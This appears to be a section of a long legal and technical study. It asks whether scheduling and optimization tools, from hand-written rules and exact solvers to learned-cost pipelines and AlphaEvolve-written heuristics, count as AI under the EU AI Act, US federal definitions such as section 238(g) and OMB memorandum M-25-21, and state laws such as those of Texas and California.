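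Combining the factors is also difficult. Groß classifies ChatGPT as AI because it scores high on all three, and a booking system with fixed rules as not AI because it scores low on all three. But S scores high on one factor and low on another, and its score on the third is disputed.

### Inferring how to decide

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists and lawyers before the Guidelines, interprets "infers how" in the AI Act literally. Under this test, a system must work out its method of deciding, not just the decision. The same reading would exclude solvers under the OECD definition.

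They illustrate this with software that decides asylum claims. The software is AI if it learned its method from data, but not if it deduces each decision from rules that people wrote, no matter how complex the rules are or how much depends on the result. They compare the rule-based software to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A compiler can be extremely complex, but people specified how it works.

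Hermanns and colleagues also describe a system between these cases, which uses logic alone, with no training data, but infers a method for deciding claims before applying it. This system would be AI. They doubt that it can exist, because people define the semantics of logic-based systems and the logicians they informally asked didn't support the idea either.

On this reading, S falls outside the definition because it deduces a roster much as the rule-based asylum system deduces a decision. H, Q and R fall outside for the same reason. N is AI because training produced its method. Logistic regression probably is too, since Hermanns and colleagues say that systems that learn from data in some form will clearly be AI.

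The reading follows the definition's wording closely, and it explains why a compiler isn't AI, which a complexity test can't easily do. But under this reading, Recital 12's logic- and knowledge-based approaches cover very little. Hermanns and colleagues answer that almost every program could fit that phrase, so it needs a narrow interpretation. They accept that expert systems with an extensive knowledge base might be an exception. The Commission has since classified such systems as AI, and if they are an exception, it is hard to explain why S shouldn't be one too. Hermanns and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Krönke, who argues that the Act should cover complex rule-based systems because they can share typical risks of AI, such as a lack of transparency.

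The line between "how" and "what" can also depend on timing. Suppose an employer runs S on Sunday for every possible absence and stores the replacement rosters. When a worker calls in sick on Monday, the program looks up the matching roster. Arguably, the program inferred on Sunday how to handle absences, without learning from any data. If the employer instead ran S on Monday after the call, S would infer only a roster. Hermanns and colleagues could fairly object that a stored list of answers isn't a method, though a list that covers every case does the same job.

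### Comparing the results

| Tool | Fraunhofer level | Three factors | Infers how to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | Low on all three | No |
| S | 0, though the framework isn't meant for it | Disputed on development, high on operation, low on output | No, unless the exception for expert systems extends to it |
| H and Q | As for S | As for S, but higher on output if randomness counts | As for S |
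| Logistic-regression scorecard | 1 to 3a, depending on the workflow | High on development, low on operation, fairly high on output | Probably |
| N | 4, if a deep neural network | High on development and output, low on operation | Yes |

The three factors give S and the scorecard nearly opposite profiles. The scorecard uses a lot of data but only applies a formula to each applicant, whereas S uses no training data but searches every time. (The scorecard's score on output reflects Groß's use of automated credit rating as an example of a task with discretion.) A test based only on learning will favor including the scorecard, and one based on search will favor including S.

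*Towards a Technical Definition of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Software Systems* (Nolle, 2025) takes the second approach much further and defines AI as software that uses search heuristics to find solutions in vast search spaces. On a large ward, H would clearly qualify, though it is probably outside the definition under the Guidelines. S would qualify if the shortcuts in its search count as heuristics. But six possible rosters are not a vast search space, so whether either system qualifies would depend on the number of workers, as it would under a test based on complexity.

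An authority could apply the "infers how" reading mostly from documents, because a technical description normally states whether developers trained any part of a system on data. A description that mentions branch and bound or simulated annealing would also be enough to apply the operation factor under its 2024 wording. The output factor requires judgment about the task. For example, one question in Simpliant Legal's questionnaire is whether people can interpret the results differently, and two honest people could disagree about that for the same roster.

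The Fraunhofer levels require the most evidence to apply. A finished scorecard may not reveal whether a decision tree or an analyst chose its bins, as the nearly identical points for late payments show. An authority would need the development code and a record of what the experts changed, or it would have to rely on the lender's account.

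## Solvers with learned parts and heuristics written by AI

The exact solver in the roster example (S) learns nothing from data, but developers now often combine such solvers with machine learning. A learned model can speed up the solver's search, or it can predict the costs that the solver minimizes, as in version L. An AI system can also write a short fixed rule that people use in a program with no learned model.

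### Learning where to search

A bad choice of what to branch on makes branch and bound slower. In the roster example, the solver branched on worker A and had to explore only one branch, which contained two rosters. If it branches on C instead, the bounds are 16 with C on early, 13 with C on late and 14 with C on night. It explores the late branch first, where no roster costs less than 18, and then the night branch, where it finds the roster that costs 15. It reaches the same answer but checks four rosters instead of two.

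A method called strong branching makes better choices by first solving two linear programs for each variable it might branch on, to see how much each choice would raise the bound. This keeps the search small but takes a lot of computing. Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026), in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, trained regression models to predict strong branching's scores from features of each variable. The models have fewer than 4 percent as many parameters as the neural network used for comparison.

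The researchers tested the models inside the solver SCIP on four types of generated problems. On large combinatorial auctions, in which bidders compete for bundles of items, the models cut the average time by 25 percent, from 137 seconds under SCIP's default rule to 103. The neural network took 120 seconds even with a graphics processor, and full strong branching finished only 24 of 100 runs within an hour. The same kind of model cut the average time by only about 6 percent on large set-covering problems, but by about 57 percent on large independent-set problems, which ask for the largest group of points in a network in which no two are directly connected. The researchers trained a separate model for each type of problem, so an employer would probably have to train one on its own rosters.

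The learned model can affect who works nights only if two rosters tie for the lowest total, or if the employer stops the solver early and takes the best roster found so far. In both cases, the objective function stays the same.

The European Commission has this kind of model in mind in paragraph 42 of the Guidelines, which excludes aids to optimization. Under paragraph 45, such systems may be excluded if their automatic adjustments improve "computational performance" and don't adjust the "decision making models in an intelligent way". A learned branching model fits that description well, so using one is no reason to treat the solver differently from S. It would be strange if adding machine learning to a solver made it less likely to count as AI, though a vendor might claim that the learned part takes the whole product outside the definition.

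### Learning the costs

Sierra Leone provides free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but distributes them to health facilities only once a quarter. Some facilities ran out while others had a surplus, and officials reported that about 42 percent of facility requests went unfilled. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues built a system with the government to allocate the stock better (*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, 2026).

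The system first predicts demand for each product at each facility with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A linear program then divides the stock to minimize expected unmet demand. Because each facility had at most 37 months of records per product, the model is trained on data from all facilities together. For places with poor records, it also uses an estimate based on local population size. The team retrains the model every quarter.

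In the second quarter of 2023, the government used the system in five of its 16 districts, selected at random. Consumption of the allocated products rose by an estimated 19 percent compared with a weighted combination of facilities in the other districts. The number of districts is small, and consumption is a proxy for unmet demand, which nobody records directly. But the random selection makes the estimate more credible, and the two groups showed no significant differences before the rollout. The government then extended the system to the whole country. Planners can override the allocations but mostly followed them, with an overlap of between 0.89 and 1, where 1 means full agreement.

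The EU AI Act doesn't govern medicine deliveries in Sierra Leone, but the system used for them has the same design as version L. To see how a prediction can change a roster, suppose L's learned model predicts a cost of 7 for B's early shift, where the employer's table has 3. The roster with A on late, B on early and C on night then appears to cost 19, so the solver picks A on late, B on night and C on early, which costs 17. B now works nights instead of C, although nobody has changed the solver. Any prediction above 5 for that shift has the same effect.

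An equally large error elsewhere might not matter. If the model predicted 5 instead of 9 for A's night shift, the best roster would still have C on nights. For a similar reason, when training their model, Chung and colleagues gave more weight to facilities that were likely to run short, where a wrong forecast does more harm.

If the model derived the 7 from B's record of late arrivals, the tool would be allocating shifts based on individual behavior, which is on the Act's high-risk list. The learned cost could then affect both whether the tool is AI and whether it is high-risk.

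### The weather model and the satellite

L should be an AI system by the standard in paragraph 45, because the predicted cost of 7 changes what the solver minimizes, and therefore who works nights, rather than helping the solver run faster.

The European Commission's examples make this less certain. Paragraph 43 excludes weather forecasting systems that use learned models to approximate processes such as turbulence or cloud formation with less computing. Learned branching is fairly similar, because its model also replaces part of a slower calculation. But the paragraph also mentions models that estimate parameters "that are then fed into the established physics models". A vendor of L could say that its model does the same thing, since it estimates costs and feeds them into an established solver.

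The satellite example in paragraph 44 is even closer to L. The excluded system uses machine learning to predict network traffic and to allocate power and bandwidth to a satellite's transponders. This description would also fit the system in Sierra Leone if clinics replaced transponders and medicines replaced bandwidth. A better traffic forecast changes which regions get bandwidth, so the satellite system seems to qualify as AI under the Commission's own distinction.

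The examples make more sense if the exclusion covers only learned models that reproduce the results of an established method. The Commission describes the satellite system as "having similar performance to established methods", and paragraph 42 refers to models that approximate parameters "while maintaining performance". A forecaster uses a learned approximation of turbulence to get roughly the same forecast sooner. Sierra Leone, by contrast, adopted its system because it allocated medicines differently from the old spreadsheet tool, and better. On this reading, L is outside the definition only if its predictions closely match costs that the employer could have calculated by an established method.

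Other paragraphs also support including L. In paragraph 55, the Commission treats systems that learn to estimate energy consumption from smart meters and weather forecasts as AI. Paragraph 51 excludes "trivial predictors", such as a store's demand forecast based on an average. If L predicted the cost of B's early shift just by averaging past costs, the predictor would probably not count as AI, and L would be in the same position as S. If L uses a random forest or a neural network, it is very probably an AI system.

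### A seven-line rule for Google's data centers

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processor capacity, no job can use that capacity, which engineers call "stranded". Borg therefore uses a heuristic to rank the machines that could take each job.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, wrote the heuristic that Borg now uses. The agent uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best ones. According to the white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, it started from the heuristic then in production and tested new versions in a simulator, using past workloads from Google's data centers. The result is a function of seven lines. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The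 score is

$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and a higher score is better. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal, and to more when they differ. If a job would take half of both resources, the machine scores −3. If it would take 20 percent of the processor capacity and 80 percent of the memory, the machine scores −5.25. The rule thus favors machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly.

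Google checked the formula on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, then deployed it to all its data centers. The formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same figure and reports that the heuristic had by then been in production for over a year.

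The engineers had considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have put a trained neural network in the scheduler. They preferred the formula because it performed better and they could read it, debug it and predict its behavior. Those last three qualities also make it look like traditional software.

Similar rules now route warehouse workers as well as computing jobs. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes a warehouse in Poland with over 17,700 picking locations, where up to several dozen workers drive electric trucks to collect cartons. AlphaEvolve started from the company's own routing program and tested thousands of variants on 60 real tours. The scoring penalized variants that overloaded a truck or assigned the same box twice. The winning program improved routing efficiency by 10.4 percent, or more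 than 15,000 fewer kilometers a year at full scale. It is now in production and consists of readable rules that the warehouse's teams can review and adjust.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on the heuristics that reorganize stored data in its database Spanner. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that this reduced the extra data the database writes by 20 percent. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, so AI-written heuristics are likely to become more common.

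### Who defined the rule

Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". No person defined the Borg formula, so read literally, this exclusion doesn't apply to it. But to count as AI under Article 3(1), a system must also infer, and a formula that adds up four numbers seems to infer no more in use than the hand-written rule (R) does.

Suppose the employer in the roster example gives rule R to a tool like AlphaEvolve as a starting point, along with a year of old cost tables for scoring, and gets back a new rule. The new rule finds the worker with the largest cost gap between their lowest-cost open shift and their next-lowest, gives them the lowest-cost one, and repeats. B goes first, because B's early shift costs 4 less than B's late one. A then gets the late shift and C the night shift, for a total of 15, compared with 18 under R. A human planner could have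 written the same rule, so two wards could run identical programs, one written by the planner and the other by the tool. Operations researchers have long used similar rules.

If classification depends on how a rule behaves in use, both copies are outside the definition. Paragraph 61 of the Guidelines gives this view some support, since it ties classification to a system's architecture and functionality. This approach is also easier to apply, because an inspector can read the code but may not be able to find out who wrote it.

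But the same approach would exclude N, the model trained end to end. After training, a frozen neural network also applies a fixed formula, though a far longer one, and it counts as AI because of how its developers built it. Recital 12 mentions the capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", and a short scheduling rule is an algorithm. The Commission also says in paragraph 46 that basic data processing involves no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle", which includes the building phase. The paragraph on classical heuristics doesn't fit the Borg formula well either, because its example is a chess program that works without prior learning from data, while AlphaEvolve selected the formula by testing it on past workloads.

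The formula could still be AI even though AlphaEvolve derived it, because training software derives N in much the same way, and nobody concludes that N isn't AI. The formula is easier to read than N, but so is a decision tree, and the definition doesn't mention readability.

It makes more sense to ask whether a person or a machine chose the rule, and whether data shaped the choice, than to ask only who wrote the code. If an employer describes rule R to a language model and has it write the code, a person has still defined the rule. If authorship of the code decided the matter, ordinary payroll software could lose Recital 12's exclusion as soon as its developers used a coding assistant.

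People contribute a lot even when a machine makes the choice. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that the customer supplies the starting program, marks the parts open to change, and writes the script that scores each new version. But the developers of a neural network also choose its architecture and error measure, and choosing how to score a rule is different from defining the rule.

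Under the wording of Recital 12, a heuristic that a machine developed using data, like the Borg formula, is therefore probably the product of inference, and a system built on it is probably AI. This is less certain than for N, and an authority that looked only at behavior would disagree. The answer is less clear if a language model suggests the new roster rule from general knowledge and nobody tests it on past rosters, because no person defined the rule, but it wasn't selected using data about the task either.

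Later human review probably doesn't change the answer unless the reviewer replaces the rule. This follows Poretschkin's distinction between merging a few of a scorecard's bins and replacing them all. To count as the author, an engineer would have to replace the Borg formula with a new one rather than change one number in it.

A person who approves a rule has not defined it alone, as the phrase "defined solely" requires. If approval were enough, the tool's legal status would also depend on how carefully somebody had read the code, which would be hard to prove years later. It could still be argued that a person who understands and adopts a seven-line rule has defined it, much as a parliament makes a law that officials drafted. That argument has some force for a rule this short, but almost none for a neural network that nobody can read.

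### The component or the pipeline

As with the credit scorecards, several of these answers depend on whether one classifies the whole tool or only part of it. The finished Borg formula, examined on its own, looks much like R.

If the parts of L are classified separately, the predictor is probably AI but only estimates costs, and the solver that assigns the shifts may not be AI. Neither part is then clearly an AI system that allocates work, although the whole tool allocates work using learned predictions. Separate classification would also give vendors a reason to split a product in two. The definition covers a system that produces outputs such as decisions, and in L both parts together produce the decision about who works nights.

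Some products combine the learned part and the optimizer in a single program. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes a learned model in Borg that predicts how long each virtual machine (a computing job that behaves like a separate computer) will keep running. For one kind of job, the model predicts a lifetime of 0.2 days at the start, but another four days if the job is still running after a day. Borg uses these predictions to rank host machines. The model has run in production since early 2024 and has raised the share of empty hosts by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points.

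Google compiled the model into Borg's scheduler because a separate prediction server would have depended on the same scheduler to run. An inspector classifying Borg component by component would have to decide where the learned model ends and the rest of the scheduler begins.

Assessing the whole pipeline, however, can rate a solver too high. The branching models of Bayramoğlu and colleagues drop variables automatically during training, which puts them at level 2 on the Fraunhofer scale. If the highest-level component always set the level of the whole, a solver containing one of these models would also be at level 2. Yet it would normally return the same roster as S, which is at level 0, because a model that only directs the search usually doesn't change how costs map to rosters.

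A reasonable test is whether changing the learned part would change the output for the same input, ignoring differences caused by ties and time limits. L's predictor counts under this test, and a learned branching rule doesn't. The test still gives a sensible answer when an AI system wrote the branching rule. *BiFE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write such rules as code, checks how often each rule agrees with strong branching, and then tries the most promising ones on real problems. The resulting rules outperform SCIP's default on ordinary processors, but a solver that uses one still minimizes the costs it receives.

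| Tool | Classifying only the solver or finished rule | Classifying the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Solver with a learned or AI-written branching rule | As S | As S |
| L, with a random forest or neural network | As S | Very probably AI |
| Scheduling rule that a machine developed against data | As R | Probably AI |
| Rule that a person chose and a language model coded | As R | As R |

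## United States federal definitions

No single federal definition of AI governs private companies in the United States. Congress and the executive branch have defined the term several times, each time for a particular statute, order or program, and most of the resulting rules bind only the government. For example, no general federal AI law applies to a private hospital that assigns night shifts with an exact solver (S), but a federal hospital must follow rules that use a definition Congress wrote for the military.

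That definition is in section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Congress may have meant it as a stopgap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), section 238 also told the Secretary of Defense to define AI by 13 August 2019, but the government still had no official definition three months after that date. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, now applies the section 238(g) definition across the executive branch.

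A second definition, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), is in the chapter on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a federal research program. S probably meets one of the two definitions but not the other.

### The five alternatives in section 238(g)

Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) treats section 238(g) as five definitions, so a system needs to meet only one. The table paraphrases them.

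| Alternative | R: hand-written rule | S: exact solver | H and Q: annealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Works in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or learns from data | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| (2) Solves tasks that require human-like planning or another human-like ability | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| (3) Is designed to think or act like a human | No | No | No |
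| (4) Is a set of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| (5) Is designed to act rationally | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |

Of the definition's alternatives, acting rationally fits S best. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. S does this with the roster. Simulated annealing (H) and the quantum annealer (Q) also search for the best roster. They aren't guaranteed to find it, but this alternative depends on what the designers intended. R is harder to place because its programmer also wanted a cheap roster, but the rule never compares whole rosters and produces one that costs 18 instead of 15.

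S plans and reasons but doesn't learn, and this alternative doesn't require it to. In the text that Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces, Congress gives the example of a software agent or robot that achieves goals through "perception, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, decision making, and acting". Congress introduced this example with the word "including", so the listed abilities are not conditions for meeting the alternative.

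The planning alternative depends on "human-like", which could describe the task or the program's method. Grammatically, it describes the abilities that the *task* requires. One could argue that the roster does not require human-like planning, since S solves it with arithmetic. But the same argument would exclude most successful AI from the definition, because any program that does a task in an inhuman way shows that the task does not require human-like abilities.

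The alternative on cognitive tasks is similarly ambiguous. "Approximate" presumably means "imitate" here, so exact answers don't disqualify S. R may fit this alternative best, because it copies a shortcut a busy planner might take.

R arguably also qualifies under the first alternative if the employer posts its rosters without reading them, since the costs vary from week to week and nobody oversees the result. But payroll software would arguably qualify for much the same reasons, and Congress probably meant more than new numbers in the same format. Section 238(g) therefore probably covers S, H and Q and doesn't clearly exclude R.

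### 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) and models made automatically

The first sentence of 9401(3) nearly repeats the OECD's 2019 wording, so all four versions of the roster tool meet it, including R.

A second sentence makes the definition much harder to meet. In the U.S. Code (2024), AI systems use machine and human inputs to perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and "use model inference to formulate options for information or action".

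S meets the perception requirement with little difficulty, since a person may supply the input. The same is true of the last function, since S derives a roster from a model. The requirement on how the model is made is harder to meet, because the employer's modeler wrote the integer program behind S. The OECD's expert group had accepted models that people build by hand, but Congress mentioned only automated analysis.

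S's software builds each week's model automatically from the new costs, and a vendor could argue that this is enough for S to qualify. Q's software does even more of the model building automatically. With a penalty of 10, for example, it turns the cost of 2 for A's early shift into a weight of −18. But both programs are substituting numbers into a formula a person chose, which is a weak kind of "analysis". The solver with learned predictions (L) and the end-to-end model (N) pass easily, because training derives their models from data.

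One could also read the second sentence as a description of how AI systems usually work rather than a requirement. R would then be AI, along with a great deal of ordinary software, so the stricter reading is more plausible.

The Treasury Department adapted this text into a less ambiguous definition for its rules on US investment in certain foreign technology companies. The definition of *AI system* in 31 CFR 850.202 uses "i.e." to connect the general description to the three functions, which makes them part of the test. It also requires "automated or algorithmic statistical analysis". S does no statistics, and H's random draws are not analysis. These rules bind private parties, but they cover investments, so they don't govern how an employer treats a rostering tool.

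Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025, uses the definition in 9401(3), as the notes to the U.S. Code show. OMB cites that order at the start of its current memorandum on agencies' use of AI, but adopts the definition in section 238(g). S could therefore be AI under the memorandum but not under the order.

### OMB's rules for federal agencies

OMB's 2024 memorandum M-24-10 set out a government-wide framework with requirements for risk assessments, transparency and waivers (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). On 3 April 2025 OMB rescinded it and issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). M-25-21 was still in use in October 2026, when the Department of Transportation cited it as a basis for its list of AI uses.

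OMB adopts the section 238(g) definition in M-25-21 and adds four points of "technical context" to guide its interpretation. One lists several branches of machine learning as AI, without limiting AI to them, and another includes systems with any degree of autonomy. The other two matter more for optimization tools.

Under OMB's guidance, a lack of technical complexity doesn't make any system "too simple to qualify as covered AI". OMB's examples are a small number of parameters, the type of model and the amount of training data. The European Commission took nearly the opposite approach when it excluded some systems for their limited capacity to infer. A credit scorecard based on logistic regression has a disputed status in the EU but is fairly clearly AI if a US agency uses it. Similarly, an agency can't dismiss S because it has only three workers to schedule.

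OMB's definition excludes robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a scripted series of clicks and entries, and "other systems whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It also excludes systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly. Simplicity is not a ground for exclusion, but R is excluded because a person wrote its rule. By the same logic, a huge program of hand-written tax rules is not AI, while a regression with two learned weights is. The exclusion would not cover a scheduling rule that a machine developed against past data, such as the Borg formula at Google, because no person defined it.

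M-25-21 offers only weak further evidence on whether solvers are AI. OMB lists operations researchers among "AI and AI-enabling roles", but the list also includes attorneys, so it doesn't imply that the methods used in each role are AI. The memo defines an AI model as a component that implements "AI technology" and uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". Branch and bound is a computational technique, but the definition doesn't settle whether it is AI technology.

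L is easier to classify than S. OMB applies the memorandum to "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI". The solver in L relies on learned cost predictions to choose a roster, so the memorandum covers that function even if a solver alone is not AI.

The classification could affect C, who works the night shift, if the employer is a federal hospital. OMB presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for setting the terms or conditions of federal employment, and one of its examples is reassigning workers to new tasks or teams. A weekly roster may or may not meet that standard. If it does, the agency has to test the tool before use, assess its impact, monitor it and, where appropriate, offer human review and a chance to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular tool, but only after determining in writing that they would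 increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

### Whether a person's constraints define the roster

The exclusion for human-defined rules applies to S only if those rules define its behavior. The simplest argument that they do is that the program contains nothing else. People wrote the constraints, the costs and the search, and with the original cost table these allow exactly one answer.

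But determining an answer is different from defining it. Suppose the modeler adds a constraint that A may not work the late shift. This rules out two of the six rosters, and the lowest total among the rest is 18. Two rosters have that total, one with B on nights and the other with C. A rule that mentions only A can therefore move the night shift from C to B, an effect nobody defined. As with any tie, which of the two rosters S returns depends on the solver's code.

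A strict reader would reply that people wrote that code too, and that programmers are often surprised by what their rules do. A tax program can produce a bill nobody expected while only applying rules. This reply is harder to dismiss in the United States than in the EU, because the AI Act mentions logic- and knowledge-based approaches and OMB names no counterpart to them in M-25-21, so expert systems could be excluded.

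The wording around the exclusion favors reading it more narrowly. OMB put it between robotic process automation and systems that copy a practice exactly, both of which repeat steps somebody has already laid out. The modeler behind S specified what makes a roster valid and cheap, but not the steps for assigning shifts. Section 238(g) also mentions planning and reasoning separately from learning, and those words would add very little if only learned behavior could count as AI.

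S is therefore more likely AI than not under M-25-21, though an agency could reasonably argue otherwise. The same is true of H and Q. Read very literally, the word "only" slightly strengthens the case that they are AI, because random draws and physical processes aren't human-defined rules. But it would be odd for that to decide the matter, since adding a coin toss to R wouldn't make R AI.

| Definition | R | S | H and Q |
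|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g) alone | Unclear | Probably AI | Probably AI |
| 9401(3), first sentence only | AI | AI | AI |
| 9401(3), with all three functions required | Probably not AI | Probably not AI | Probably not AI |
| Treasury's investment rule | Not AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| Section 238(g) as OMB interprets it | Not AI | Disputed, but probably AI | Disputed, but probably AI |

### What agencies put in their inventories

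Federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, which gives some evidence of how officials apply the definition. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to use section 238(g) with the technical context from M-25-21 and, when unsure, to "err on the side of inclusion". An agency that can't decide whether S is AI should therefore probably list it.

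NASA's summary of its 2024 inventory, which predates M-25-21, includes tools of this general kind: the ASPEN Mission Planner for planning and scheduling missions, CLASP for scheduling and allocating resources, and the planner on board the Perseverance rover on Mars. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory describes CLASP on its AI website as a long-range scheduler for instruments in space or on aircraft. NASA describes none of these three tools as learning from data, whereas another entry, MLNav, has machine learning in its name.

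This is decent evidence that at least one agency treats planning and scheduling as AI in their own right. It doesn't show how NASA would classify S, because the descriptions omit the tools' algorithms. NASA is also unusual in having researchers who have long regarded automated planning as a branch of AI. A hospital administrator who buys rostering software may not think of it as AI.

Other agencies use the same vocabulary for different things. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, has an inventory entry called "Facilities and Property Management Optimization". According to GSA, the tool uses predictive analytics to forecast energy use and improve maintenance scheduling. Here "optimization" refers to the goal, not the method, so searching the inventories for that word would give a misleading count.

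Federal reporting on meeting schedulers uses the term more loosely. OMB lets agencies report some common commercial uses collectively, including scheduling internal meetings "using AI" and planning travel with "AI-driven map applications". The form in *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), gives Calendly as a commercial example of AI scheduling, though OSHRC reported that it doesn't use AI for this. Calendly is best known for letting people book open slots in a calendar, which fixed rules can do. If that basic function counted, the form would treat something close to R as AI. The example may refer to Calendly's newer features, but the form doesn't distinguish them from the basic function.

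The map applications are a further complication because the statutory definition of "AI system" that OMB uses in M-25-21 excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as map navigation systems. The inventory covers "AI use cases", so the two documents don't formally conflict, but an agency may have to report the use of AI in a product that isn't an AI system under that definition.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 individual use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before. The data fields don't show how many of these involve a solver or an annealer. DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*, a guide to the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, explains the 2025 "AI Classification" field as agentic AI, generative AI or other approaches. A solver would presumably be listed under other approaches. OMB asks agencies to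 describe the data they used to train or evaluate a model, but not what the tool minimizes or what constraints it follows, which would identify S.

The inventories can also leave solvers out, because an agency that considers its solver ordinary software has no reason to list it. They don't show how many tools officials omitted. The Department of Defense doesn't have to submit an inventory of individual uses, although Congress wrote the definition for it. Data quality has also been a problem. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that 15 agencies correct or complete their inventories and make sure the data followed the official guidance.

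### Orders and bills of 2025 and 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order applies to official communications and "non-statutory documents". Sections 238(g) and 9401(3) are statutes, so their wording is unchanged.

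The Department of Transportation has already adopted the new term. In its *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), it writes that M-25-21 requires agencies to report their use of super intelligence, although the memorandum's title still refers to AI. If only the label changes, a federal hospital could list a solver for three workers and three shifts as super intelligence. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the term typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Almost nothing in the inventories would qualify under that meaning.

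The order could eventually change the substance as well. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That period ended on 28 November, and a week later Giella still found confusion about what the term means and how agencies should use it. Congress would have to enact a White House definition for it to become statute, but OMB could rewrite the technical context in M-25-21 on its own, and that context is the source of the exclusion for human-defined rules.

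Congress could also change the result for civilian agencies by amending section 238, the defense statute that OMB borrows from. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed rewriting parts of it, starting with the provision on who coordinates AI work at the Department of Defense. Changing that provision would not affect S, but changing subsection (g) could affect every agency that uses it, even if the drafters intended the change only for the military.

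For private companies, the larger question is whether federal law will preempt, or override, state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) described dozens of bills before the two chambers.

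A vendor facing a state rule on shift-assignment software normally gains if its solver isn't AI. If a federal law preempted state regulation of AI, the vendor would instead gain if the solver were AI, because the state rule could no longer apply to it. If Congress used the definition in section 238(g), the preemption would probably cover the solver. If it used 9401(3), a state might be free to regulate the solver but not a neural network that does the same job. Much would also depend on whether the federal law blocked only state laws that regulate AI by name or any state law that affects it.

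## State and city definitions in the United States

Unlike most federal AI rules, state and city laws regulate private employers directly. Any federal law that preempted them would have to deal with several definitions. Some states adapt the OECD's wording, so a tool counts as AI only if it infers how to generate outputs. Other laws cover a tool because of its role in a decision, whatever method it uses. New York City's law on hiring tools combines the two approaches and excludes the exact solver (S) more clearly than any of the others.

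### The OECD's wording in Texas, California and Colorado

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, defines an AI system as one that "infers from the inputs the system receives" how to generate outputs such as decisions or recommendations. It omits the OECD's references to autonomy and adaptiveness, but this changes little because those references exclude almost nothing. As under the OECD definition, simulated annealing (H), the quantum annealer (Q) and S are probably AI, and it is unclear whether the hand-written rule (R) is. The Texas Legislature (2025) also directs in the codified text that the law be "broadly construed", which slightly favors including them.

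C, who works the night shift, gains almost nothing from this. The Texas law defines a consumer as someone acting in an individual or household context and expressly excludes people acting in an employment context. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes that the law doesn't apply to employment uses. That is probably too sweeping, because the law's ban on using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully protects classes of people and doesn't mention consumers. Whether S is AI could matter if an employer deliberately set a higher penalty in S for giving day shifts to workers of one ethnic group, but it wouldn't matter for an ordinary roster.

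California's general definition, adopted in 2024 through Assembly Bill 2885, also follows the OECD's closely, so S is probably AI there too. But the bill only standardized the term across several state codes, so any duties on an employer must come from another law that uses the term.

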